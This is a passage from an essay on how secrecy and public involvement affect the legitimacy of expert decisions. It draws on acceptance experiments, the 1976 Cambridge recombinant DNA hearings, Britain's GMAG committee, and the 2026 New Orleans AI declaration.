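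The penalty for a meeting of scientists could well be smaller. Trade negotiators act for governments, and citizens may feel more entitled to watch them than to watch a private conference. The story also gave no reason for the secrecy and did not explain how the negotiators had reached their decisions. Nobody has run the same test on a meeting under the Chatham House Rule.

A meeting's reputation for openness can also differ from how open it was. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 people, found that those who thought a process was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression came largely from what outside sources said about the process, and its actual transparency had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision.

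Critics can strongly influence how outsiders judge a closed meeting. A reader who knew the 2025 Asilomar summit only from opponents who called it a closed-door event would probably have judged it by that description. Favorable press coverage could help a secretive group in the same way.

### Liking the result

Other experiments suggest that procedure matters less than this implies. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments in Sweden that compared the effect of how a decision was made with that of whether people got what they wanted.

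Most were vignettes, such as one about a ban on religious symbols in schools, but nine involved real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each. Each class chose between donating the money to Doctors Without Borders and keeping it for a party, using a decision method assigned at random. Students stated their preference beforehand, so the researchers knew who had won and lost.

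In the 27 main experiments, getting the result they preferred typically affected people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. This was true even when a decision by experts or politicians was compared with a direct vote by everyone concerned, which ought to be the most persuasive procedure available. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference. In the last experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults read about a local ban on begging, which was controversial at the time. Their willingness to accept the decision depended heavily on whether they agreed with it and hardly at all on whether the council or a referendum had made it.

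Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports a similar result from two survey experiments on the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen had expected both to increase acceptance.

These results seem hard to reconcile with a 20-point penalty for secrecy. One reason is that Esaiasson and colleagues varied who decided and by what rules, but did not compare a closed meeting with an open one. The studies also measured different things, which some invented numbers make easier to see.

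Suppose people rate the fairness of a procedure and their acceptance of a decision from 0 to 100, and each extra point of fairness adds half a point of acceptance. Suppose also that opening a meeting raises perceived fairness by 20 points, which adds 10 points of acceptance. Liking the result also raises perceived fairness by 20 points, because people tend to think well of a procedure that gave them what they wanted. That adds 10 points of acceptance, and being pleased with the result adds 10 more directly. If a disliked decision from a closed meeting scores 40 for acceptance, a disliked decision from an open meeting scores 50, a liked decision from a closed meeting scores 60, and a liked decision from an open meeting scores 70.

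| Invented acceptance scores, 0 to 100 | Open meeting | Closed meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Person likes the result | 70 | 60 |
| Person dislikes the result | 50 | 40 |

Juhl and Hilpert held the result constant and found that secrecy did reduce support. Esaiasson and colleagues also compared different results, and found that the result mattered more than how the decision was made. Both patterns appear in the German figures. The environmental agreement negotiated in secret was about as popular as the trade agreement negotiated openly (57% against 56%).

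Researchers once expected more from good procedures because surveys repeatedly found that people who call a procedure fair are much more willing to accept the decision. But some of them call it fair because they got the outcome they wanted. Esaiasson and colleagues found this bias in 25 of their 27 main experiments.

A smaller effect can still change what people do if they are close to resisting. If the people in the invented table protest whenever their acceptance falls below 45, opponents will protest against the closed decision but reluctantly accept the open one, while supporters will accept either. Openness would then matter most for the people who lost, who are usually the ones an organiser has to worry about.

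The comparison also assumes that people know what result they want. Nearly everyone has an opinion on begging or a class party, but few people have one on the right containment level for a virus experiment. When an agreement is too technical for people to judge, they may rely more on how the experts reached it and who those experts were.

### Which experts, and whether they agree

In early 2025 researchers in Finland asked 2,546 people to judge policy proposals that came from university researchers, a think tank or the government. In the first of two experiments, people rated a research report about 8 points more likely to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, when it came from university researchers rather than the government. They also rated changing government policy to match the report about 3 points more desirable. When the report came from a think tank, they rated the change about 7 points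 less desirable than when it came from the government.

University researchers gained the most credibility on inflation, about 13 points, and less on the more divisive subjects of immigration (7) and climate change (5). In the second experiment, the researchers' backing made a proposal to ban lawful demonstrations 4 or 5 points more acceptable, but its average rating was still only 23. People apparently give scientists some extra credibility, but won't accept a proposal just because scientists back it.

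Finns have high trust in their universities, so the figures may not carry over to other countries. The gap in trust between academics and company employees probably does, and it creates a problem for the Chatham House Rule. Readers who do not know which group wrote a text may assume that company employees did, or may trust company employees' work as if academics had written it.

In *Do Populists Listen to Expertise*, Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 7,500 people in five countries and found that populists were less willing to accept expert advice. Populists typically see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a self-serving elite, and a private meeting of specialists fits that view.

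It is less clear whether experts should present a united front. Judges are a useful comparison because they deliberate in private and then publish their reasons, sometimes with dissents. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (2019), a study of reactions to Norway's Supreme Court, describes conflicting findings from the United States. Several studies suggest that unanimous rulings win more support, but in one of them dissents made opponents of a ruling more accepting, apparently because they saw that someone had argued their side. An expert group that publishes its disagreements might similarly lose a little support overall but gain some among the people most likely to resist its conclusions.

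### Telling people what experts think

Experts who agree often hope that announcing their agreement will persuade everyone else. The best evidence that it can comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccination in the Czech Republic, published in *Nature* in 2022. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines, while the most common guess among the public was 50%. They told the true figure to a randomly chosen part of a sample of 2,101 people and followed the whole sample for nine months. Vaccination was about four percentage points higher among those who were told the figure.

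Announcements about climate change have had less effect. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an online experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message clearly improved readers' estimates of how many scientists agree, but it made them only slightly more convinced and worried, and it did not directly increase their support for public action.

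The difference makes sense if people rely on experts mainly for facts. Someone deciding whether to get a vaccine wants to know whether it is safe, and a doctor's opinion settles much of that. But support for a carbon tax also depends on who will pay, and climate scientists have no special authority on that question. An expert agreement on a dangerous technology involves both kinds of question, so announcing the consensus may persuade people that a hazard exists without persuading them to accept the proposed limits.

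Scientists and the public can disagree for a long time, as they have over genetically modified food, a product of the methods that the biologists debated at Asilomar. In Pew Research Center surveys in 2014, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said such food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. When Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 13% thought the food safe and 48% thought it unsafe. In the United States, 27% thought it safe and 38% unsafe. Because the later survey let people answer that they did not know enough, the American figures do not show that trust fell, but they also give no sign that the public had adopted the scientists' view.

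Many opponents of genetically modified crops also object to corporate control of seeds or to the lack of labels, and a consensus on safety does not address those objections. The Asilomar statement could not address them either, because the organisers had left most such questions off the agenda.

The Czech doctors also differed from participants in a closed meeting because they answered a survey separately, and their 90% agreement reflected the views of a large part of the profession. Agreement among 90% of the people at a conference reflects only the views of those the organisers invited. Organisers who want to tell the public what experts think could survey the whole field on their text after the meeting and publish the results, including how many disagreed.

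## When a local public reopens the question: Cambridge, 1976, and after

The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could stop a decision made in a closed meeting, unlike participants in a survey experiment, who can only call it unfair. They could do so because the laboratories were in their city, which had legal powers over building and public health.

### A classified advertisement and a newspaper story

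Early in 1976 Harvard wanted to turn part of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 laboratory, the second-highest grade of containment. City rules required a public meeting, and Harvard advertised one in the classified pages of the *Cambridge Chronicle* on 19 February. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the notice described plans to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

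Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built it, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. When a university committee on controversial research considered the plan, worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch. On 8 June the weekly newspaper *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

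In that story Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, tried to calm people by asking "Why talk just about Cambridge?" Visitors came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, so an escaped organism would be a problem for the whole world. This argument is unlikely to have reassured people who lived nearby. The city manager told the paper that nobody had raised a health issue.

A secretary noticed the article and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He knew no molecular biology, but he had spent years picking fights with Harvard, which pleased his voters and sometimes got results. Once, after he proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, the university improved its buses. Many of his supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long resented officials who placed factories there without thinking about residents' health. Vellucci suspected that his own father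 had died of a disease caught at work there.

### The hearings

The council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. People picketed outside with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", the local news site Cambridge Day reported fifty years later. Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

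Councillors asked the scientists whether the risk was zero. The scientists answered honestly, in probabilities, but the answer was poorly received. Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in a crowded city. By the logic of the containment levels, they obviously would be. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

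The scientists' earlier caution counted against them. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the researchers' willingness to pause as a sign of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire." Councillor Saundra Graham similarly thought the scientists must be deeply divided if politicians, who were "known to make crazy decisions", now had to settle the matter.

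At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council narrowly approved the three-month moratorium and asked for a citizens' board to study the hazards. With an extension, the moratorium lasted until February 1977.

### A board without research biologists

City manager James Sullivan explained in a letter to the council how he had chosen the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists. He rejected that too, since the city faced the question only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists who had not already taken sides.

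Sullivan instead appointed residents, none of whom did biological research. They included a specialist in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital and a businessman who had once been mayor. The health commissioner was the first chair. Scheffler describes one member, Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, so the board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan had hoped.

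The board had the narrow task of considering whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". It could hire consultants, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from residents. The members met twice a week for four months. According to The Harvard Crimson, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. This was much longer than the whole Asilomar meeting.

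The board's members treated the inquiry like a trial and wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". No laboratory could literally meet that standard, and in practice the board asked what precautions would make the remaining risk tolerable. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. It finished its report in December 1976, and the council received it in January. George Wald, a Nobel-winning biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

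### What the board accepted and what it added

The board accepted the NIH guidelines in full and recommended extra rules, most of which the council made law. The table summarises the extra rules in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). "EK2" was the NIH's name for bacteria weakened enough that they should rarely survive outside a laboratory.

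| Subject | What Cambridge added to the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| Most hazardous work | A ban on anything that needed more than P3 containment with an EK2 host |
| Other P3 work | At least an EK2 host in every experiment |
| University biohazards committees | A technicians' representative, and a community member approved by a city board |
| Training | A written manual and compulsory safety training for all laboratory staff |
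| Workers' health | Attempts to detect escaped organisms in workers' bodies, and a report to the city on any unusual illness |
| Organisms | Checks on the purity of the host strain and on resistance to common antibiotics |
| Enforcement | A city biohazards committee with site visits, fines of $200 a day and the power to close a laboratory |
| Later relaxation | City approval before anyone could use a lower containment level set by the NIH |

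The technical additions were modest. The bigger change was that technicians and neighbours, who had no representatives at Asilomar, now had places on the committees that supervised the work. The NIH also could no longer loosen a precaution in Cambridge without the city's agreement.

On 7 February 1977 the council passed the ordinance 9–0. Vellucci voted for it only after his own proposal for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit to record his opposition. Ackermann, who had steered the board's proposals through the council, thought the research worthwhile and doubted that the city could stop it. Dalton's report quotes her as saying that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would do the research "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

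### Who bears the risk, and who decides

At Asilomar the participants had mostly asked how dangerous each experiment was and what precautions it needed. People can agree on the answers and still disagree about whether to allow a laboratory. Suppose everyone accepts that a proposed laboratory has a one in 100,000 chance each year of releasing something harmful. A biologist in California may find this risk well worth taking for knowledge that could help millions of patients. A family across the street may not, because they would be among the first to fall ill and would gain no more from the research than anyone else. Better evidence about the probability of a release would not settle their disagreement.

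This is why the hearings kept returning to local details. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. When a Harvard biochemist offered assurances about safety, Vellucci recalled fishing in the Charles River as a boy and finding it full of dead fish one morning. Such details would have seemed trivial at an international conference, but residents could see from them who would be hurt first.

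The board said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its task, and that scientists should not weigh the risks against the benefits within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It thought lay members had an advantage because they lacked an "empathy factor", a scientist's reluctance to lose colleagues their grants or drive them to another city. This is a fair point about a meeting like Asilomar, where people were writing rules for their friends. Residents might have had the opposite bias, because they would bear the risk and receive little of the credit, but the board still allowed most of the research.

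Massachusetts law let towns prevent anything they judged a danger to public health, so Cambridge did not have to win the scientific argument. In the 1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little challenged the city's ban on toxic chemicals that the firm was studying for the Defense Department. The state's highest court sided with the city and held that health authorities did not have to give reasons for a regulation. The ruling gives residents strong protection, but a health board that never explains its decisions could become as closed as a private conference.

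### What the researchers lost

Many Harvard biologists resented the delay. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that work he wanted to do was "legal by NIH" standards but illegal in Cambridge. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. MIT had a working P3 laboratory, but Harvard was still building its own, so its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or elsewhere. Thomas Maniatis went to Cold Spring Harbor in New York to continue his research, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* reports.

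Chira writes in *Red Tape and DNA* that researchers at the University of California made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that a Harvard group said it could have pursued if the rules had allowed. This was probably the isolation of the rat insulin gene. The San Francisco researchers used an uncertified plasmid in the race to isolate it.

These losses were real for the people concerned but seem to have been temporary. LeRoy Walters, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules together set the whole field back two or three years at most. He served on the NIH committee, so he is not a disinterested judge. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, conceded that Cambridge biologists felt severely handicapped but was unmoved by complaints that suitably weakened organisms did not exist yet. He thought the rule gave the biologists "a motivation to create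 them".

### Why Congress passed nothing

The NIH guidelines applied only to researchers with federal money, so a company could ignore them. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts thought the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, one of his bills would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a summary by a congressional staff member, describes a milder House bill, a two-year stopgap that would extend the NIH's safety requirements to private work.

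Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Spivak and colleagues suggest that ethical concerns never reached a critical mass, but Congress seems to have come closer to legislating than this implies. An Office of Technology Assessment history, available from the Federation of American Scientists, describes legislation as at one stage almost certain to pass.

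Much of the trouble was over local rules like those in Cambridge. Harvard wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules. It helped form a group of universities called "Friends of DNA" and hired a lobbyist. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reports that it even drafted a bill. When an amendment weakened the override clause in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Kennedy defended the right of towns to be stricter, and a White House adviser told Chira that he would hate to undo the "liveable compromise" in Cambridge. In Putnam's terms, the two sides' win-sets barely overlapped. They reached no agreement, so the local rules stayed in place.

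Meanwhile the sense of danger was fading. Many scientists testified that they had exaggerated the hazards at first, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines. Critics suspected it of rushing to relax them before Congress could act, which the NIH denied. Xconomy adds that the chairs of the House committee and the subcommittee shaping the bill disliked each other. By 1979 the NIH had also added more outsiders to its own committee, which weakened the case for a new agency.

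### How the rules came to suit companies

Biotechnology executives publicly complained about local rules, but Scheffler found a different attitude in the internal papers of Biogen, which scientists had founded in Geneva in 1978. Biogen had spread its laboratories across countries so that no single government could shut it down. One founder, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, had done gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared that the Cambridge rules would delay him.

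In 1980 Biogen wanted an American laboratory. An investor warned against Cambridge because of its biohazards committee, but the company's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard or MIT. A Biogen executive found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. The executive preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain.

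Biogen's enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. The committee had also lost so many members that it could barely function. Biogen still negotiated a new ordinance. The old rules were written for research in flasks, and even a pilot factory would use at least ten times as much bacterial culture as a typical academic laboratory.

At tense hearings, residents of East Cambridge said they were frightened, and the reconvened review board learned that some local sewers were wooden pipes more than a century old that leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers and accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. But it refused to seek a new permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and feared that the city might later refuse to renew its permit. The city settled for an annual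 inspection.

In April 1981 the council passed the revised ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci voting against it. Companies had to share the cost of enforcement. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Graham asked, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen's president said the ordinance contained "no surprises".

Another company, the Genetics Institute, had trouble when it tried to settle in a city without rules for recombinant DNA research. Late in 1980 it chose a former silversmith's building in Somerville. In a letter to the city, the company blamed the early fears about recombinant DNA on "left wing radicals" and publicity-seeking politicians, although the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium had been neither. One founder, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting, where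 an alderman pointed out that the research had frightened scientists themselves five years earlier and asked how they thought Somerville felt about it now. The city refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the research, so the company gave up the site.

The Genetics Institute then tried Boston, where residents of the Mission Hill neighbourhood were already fighting nearby hospitals over a power plant. Hundreds of them came to hearings. Boston eventually adopted rules much like Cambridge's, and the company opened its laboratory there, but in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

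Lenders and landlords also liked local rules, because a laboratory could cost four times as much as an ordinary office and banks did not want to finance a building that protesters might keep empty. Some asked the Cambridge committee to confirm that a company had its permit. An industry association later offered towns a model ordinance based on the Cambridge one, and from 2009 it rated them from "bronze" to "platinum" on how ready they were for biotechnology. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules. Cambridge Day reports that 130 companies now hold permits in Cambridge.

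This is good evidence that companies valued predictable rules, because Biogen's executives had no reason to flatter Cambridge in private. It is much weaker evidence that the rules made the industry grow. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT in any case, and biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where companies often looked for towns that would leave them alone. The ninety ordinances also don't mean that residents debated the risks in every place that passed one. The association's model gave boards of health, rather than public hearings, the power to approve research, so towns that adopted it made the process more predictable partly by giving residents fewer chances to object.

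### What made the backlash possible

Five conditions came together in Cambridge. The research had a visible local site, and the city could stop it. Harvard professors were making the objections, so residents did not have to rely on their own knowledge of biology. Vellucci had something to gain from a fight, and many of his voters already distrusted the university. Secrecy made all this worse, but a badly advertised meeting would have mattered less if nobody who found out about it had been able to act. The table compares Cambridge with three later cases.

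| Condition | Cambridge, 1976 | Genome meeting, 2016 | Alameda, 2024 | Biogen, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible local site | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Body able to stop the work | City council | None nearby | City council | City authorities |
| Expert dissenters | Several | A few, prominent | Mostly against the wider idea | Few still active |
| Politician with a motive | Yes | No | Not obviously | Yes, but now in favour |
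| Old distrust | Of Harvard | Not local | Of interfering with the climate | Yes |
| Result | Moratorium and new rules | Bad publicity | Test stopped | No objectors at the hearing |

In May 2016 about 150 scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met privately at Harvard Medical School in Boston to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The organisers asked participants not to talk to reporters or post about the meeting online. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, declined his invitation. He and the ethicist Laurie Zoloth objected in an open letter to discussing such a project behind closed doors. Among other questions, they asked whether it would be acceptable to synthesise Einstein's genome.

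George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the organisers, said they had planned an open meeting but had submitted a paper to a journal whose editors did not want them to discuss it publicly before publication. He also said that the aim was to make cells, not people, and that they would release a video. The embargo may explain the organisers' silence, but they could have postponed the meeting until the paper came out a few weeks later.

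The criticism embarrassed the organisers but went little further. No laboratory was about to open, so no neighbourhood was directly affected and no council had a permit to refuse. The organisers published their proposal in *Science* that June. They struggled to raise the large sums they wanted, and in 2018 they narrowed their first goal to making cells that resist viruses. Money and technical difficulty explain these setbacks at least as well as the bad publicity does. In 2025 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million to a separate project on synthetic human DNA and funded research on public attitudes alongside it.

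The backlash in Alameda, California, had much larger consequences. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying tiny sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They wanted to learn how the particles spread, because a similar spray might one day cool the planet by making ocean clouds reflect more sunlight. City officials said they learned of the experiment from the press. They ordered a halt in May, and in June the council voted unanimously not to let it resume.

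The researchers said that the spray was harmless and that there was far too little of it to affect the clouds or the weather. They also said they had chosen a museum ship so that the public could see the work and ask about it. The city's own consultants found no measurable health risk to the community. But the *New York Times* had reported that the organisers kept the details quiet beforehand because they feared that opponents would try to stop them. The host city had not heard of the experiment, which made it hard to present as public education.

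Alameda had no Vellucci and no long quarrel with the University of Washington, so those two conditions do not seem necessary. Few experts claimed that this particular spray was dangerous, although hundreds of academics had called for an international agreement against using such techniques at all. A visible site and a council with the power to say no were apparently enough once officials felt that nobody had consulted them. As in Cambridge, showing that the work was safe did not settle who should decide. Unlike Cambridge, Alameda did not set up a citizens' board, and the test never got a second hearing.

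The best example of a backlash that did not happen comes from Cambridge itself. In the spring of 1982 Biogen applied to build a pilot factory in the same crowded city. The factory would handle far more bacteria than the experiments that had caused the uproar in 1976, and the same authorities could refuse a permit. Yet no citizen came to the hearings to object, which the chair of the biohazards committee called "the biggest news".

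On 4 June a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. City officials questioned the company's president, who then took water samples from the sewers. Biogen still opened the factory the next year.

Two of the five conditions had changed by then. Most scientists no longer thought the research especially dangerous, and activists had moved on to issues such as human genetic screening. Cambridge had also lost many of its factories, and a new state limit on property taxes made it eager for commercial development. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci promised to "roast" him at a public hearing that year but told him privately, "don't worry I want you here". Residents also had inspections and a committee to complain to, which they had lacked in 1976. We cannot tell from this case how much each change contributed.

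The calm in Cambridge did not extend to other places. In 2003 Boston University planned a laboratory for dangerous germs in Boston's South End. Neighbours delayed it for several years, although Boston had regulated recombinant DNA since 1981. In 2022 some residents of Revere, just north of Boston, opposed turning a former racetrack into laboratories and cited the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from one.

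## What changes when affected groups are in the room

In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave technicians and neighbours places on the committees that oversaw its laboratories. Britain already had a similar national body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which met in private from December 1976 to assess planned recombinant DNA experiments. Its members included trade unionists and public-interest members as well as scientists.

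### Trade unionists on a scientific committee

British officials saw genetic engineering mainly as a danger to the people doing it. Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, traces this attitude to laboratory accidents. In 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox, and two visitors to her hospital ward died of it. A 1974 law extended workplace safety rules to universities. In August 1975 the government promised full consultation with management and unions over the new genetic techniques (Hansard, 1975).

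One union, the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS), lobbied for a central committee that included union members. Russell (1984) explains in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* that the union was more used to going to court after an accident and saw a chance to prevent one.

GMAG had 19 seats: eight for scientific and medical experts, four for the public interest, four for nominees of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), two for employers and one for the heads of universities. Shirley Williams, the minister responsible, had worried that if she appointed too many of the few scientists in the field, they would in effect regulate themselves. Hansard (1976) lists the first 13 names, which included men from the companies ICI and Beecham but no employees' representatives yet, because Williams was still consulting about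 them.

The public-interest members had no organisation behind them. Williams's department chose them without publishing any criteria, and it could also replace the awkward ones. After two years it asked one of the most critical, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, to stand down. The department said it wanted "balance and continuity", but two of the other three wanted to leave anyway, so removing Ravetz left only one of the original four.

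Laboratories sent GMAG a description of each planned experiment, and GMAG advised them which of four levels of containment to use. By mid-February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres. Four were for the highest level, 27 for the next, 40 for the second lowest and 31 for the lowest. Notification was voluntary until August 1978, when it became a legal duty for companies as well as universities. The American guidelines covered only federally funded researchers.

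### What the members could tell their own side

Union members could attend GMAG's meetings, but they could not freely report back because, until July 1978, the Official Secrets Act bound everyone on the committee. A union representative who agreed that an experiment was safe could not tell the technicians doing it what had persuaded her. This made the re-entry problem harder for union members than for the Pugwash scientists, who could at least repeat the arguments at home.

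Commercial secrets caused a further dispute. In December 1977 GMAG adopted a six-month trial procedure for proposals that a company considered especially sensitive. If the chairman agreed, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality would see the proposal. The TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and did not sign. An MP then asked Williams by what authority the chairman had "banned" them. She replied that most proposals would still go to the full group (Hansard, 1978). Nobody had banned the union members, but while they refused to sign, they could not see the proposals covered by the procedure.

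From July 1978 a different law let members disclose the committee's business if health was at risk. That seems a better rule for a body of this kind, because it protects a company's plans while letting a representative tell her members what they most need to know.

Representatives also need time to consult the people they represent. GMAG's first chairman, Gordon Wolstenholme, usually waited while the unions asked their members. William Henderson, who took over in January 1979, had promised scientists fewer delays and refused to wait. By March the committee was using criteria very close to the American ones, which employers had been pressing for. The unions had as many seats as before but much less influence.

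Henderson was one of several causes. Scientists were less worried about the hazards by then, and the Conservative government elected in May 1979 wanted a biotechnology industry. According to Hansard, when ministers later replaced GMAG, they cited a growing view among experts that the dangers, "though real", were smaller than people had feared. The new committee of 1984 kept seats for employers and employees but had none for public-interest groups.

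The wider membership did not lead GMAG to consider a broader range of issues either. When members of Parliament asked why it had not considered the broader effects of genetic engineering, the bacteriologist Mark Richmond replied that it had agreed early on not to discuss the "social ramifications of the science". The MPs were "visibly shaken", according to a report in *New Scientist* that Huzair quotes. GMAG, a mixed committee, had imposed on itself much the same limit that the organisers of Asilomar had imposed on a room full of biologists.

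### A committee without outsiders

Britain had another committee for research on known dangerous germs, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which consisted only of experts until the end of 1978. In February 1976 it sent an inspector to a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University that had no airlock, shower or changing facilities. The inspector overlooked this because the laboratory's head, Professor Bedson, had a reputation for safe work, and the two spent most of the visit discussing smallpox research.

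A photographer who worked at the university caught smallpox in August 1978 and died. Bedson killed himself. Details of the official inquiry came out only when ASTMS published its copy of the confidential report. In December 1978 the unions were offered one seat on the pathogens group.

A trade unionist on the committee might not have prevented the outbreak. The World Health Organization let the work continue even though its inspectors had also criticised the laboratory. But the inspector seems to have waived the rules out of respect for a colleague, and a union official would have had less reason to do that. The Cambridge review board had made a similar point about scientists' "empathy factor" two years earlier.

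### Whether representation calmed the British debate

Britain had nothing like the uproar in Cambridge, but GMAG was probably not the main reason. Huzair finds little public concern in Britain in the early 1970s, before GMAG existed. British officials focused on accidents to laboratory staff, while Americans argued about epidemics. Because a national body screened the experiments, a British town council also had no obvious decision to make.

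GMAG may well have prevented a narrower fight with the unions, the group best organised to start one. The United States passed up a similar chance. Before the NIH issued its 1976 guidelines, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting civic groups as well as scientists. Yi recounts that the NIH still largely followed the scientific experts.

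Some of the British calm may have come from ignorance of the decisions rather than acceptance of them. At a conference in 1979, Professor Robert Pritchard said that Britain had no public dialogue about the research and that GMAG reached its decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave [sic]".

### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI, invited a very different group to New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 people from unions, churches, political groups and campaigns met in a hotel under the Chatham House Rule. According to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), participants did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which came out of it, gives the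 dates as 26 to 28 January.

The organisers chose not to invite anyone from the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that corporate views had come to dominate other events because of the companies' size and money.

The group was politically broad but less varied in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's event page lists 100 people, among them staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation, left-wing organisers, a rabbi and a mother whose son had died copying a social media stunt. Twelve worked for the institute, and at least as many came from other groups that already study the dangers of AI or campaign about them. Only one worked for a trade union body. One organisation had selected all the participants, and most were leaders and professional advocates rather than randomly chosen citizens.

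Much of the declaration was written before the meeting. The announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), describes several earlier workshops where participants wrote the text, followed by the gathering in New Orleans "to ratify it". Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend. The institute wrote the preamble and put only its own name to it. It has apparently not published the earlier drafts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the participants changed.

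According to Nguyen, even the least popular point in the declaration won the approval of 94% of those attending, with only about five people objecting. This is remarkable because the guests, who included supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, disagreed about nearly everything other than AI. But the organisers had chosen people who were worried about AI and had already worked on the text with some of them.

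### What the signatories want

The declaration contains 33 principles, and many are much stricter than those of 2017. At Asilomar the participants had accepted AI systems that improve or copy themselves, under strict controls. The New Orleans text would rule out designing such systems at all. It would also prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Among the other demands are:

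- an off-switch for powerful systems
- independent review before developers build highly autonomous systems whose controllability is in doubt
- tests of chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts before release
- labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work
- no legal personhood for AI
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm

Other principles are as vague as those of 2017. The signatories want companies to share the benefits of AI "broadly" but give no figure or method. They do not define superintelligence or explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Joe Allen, a participant who used to report for Steve Bannon's show, told Nguyen that the group had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the published text mentions only weapons of mass destruction.

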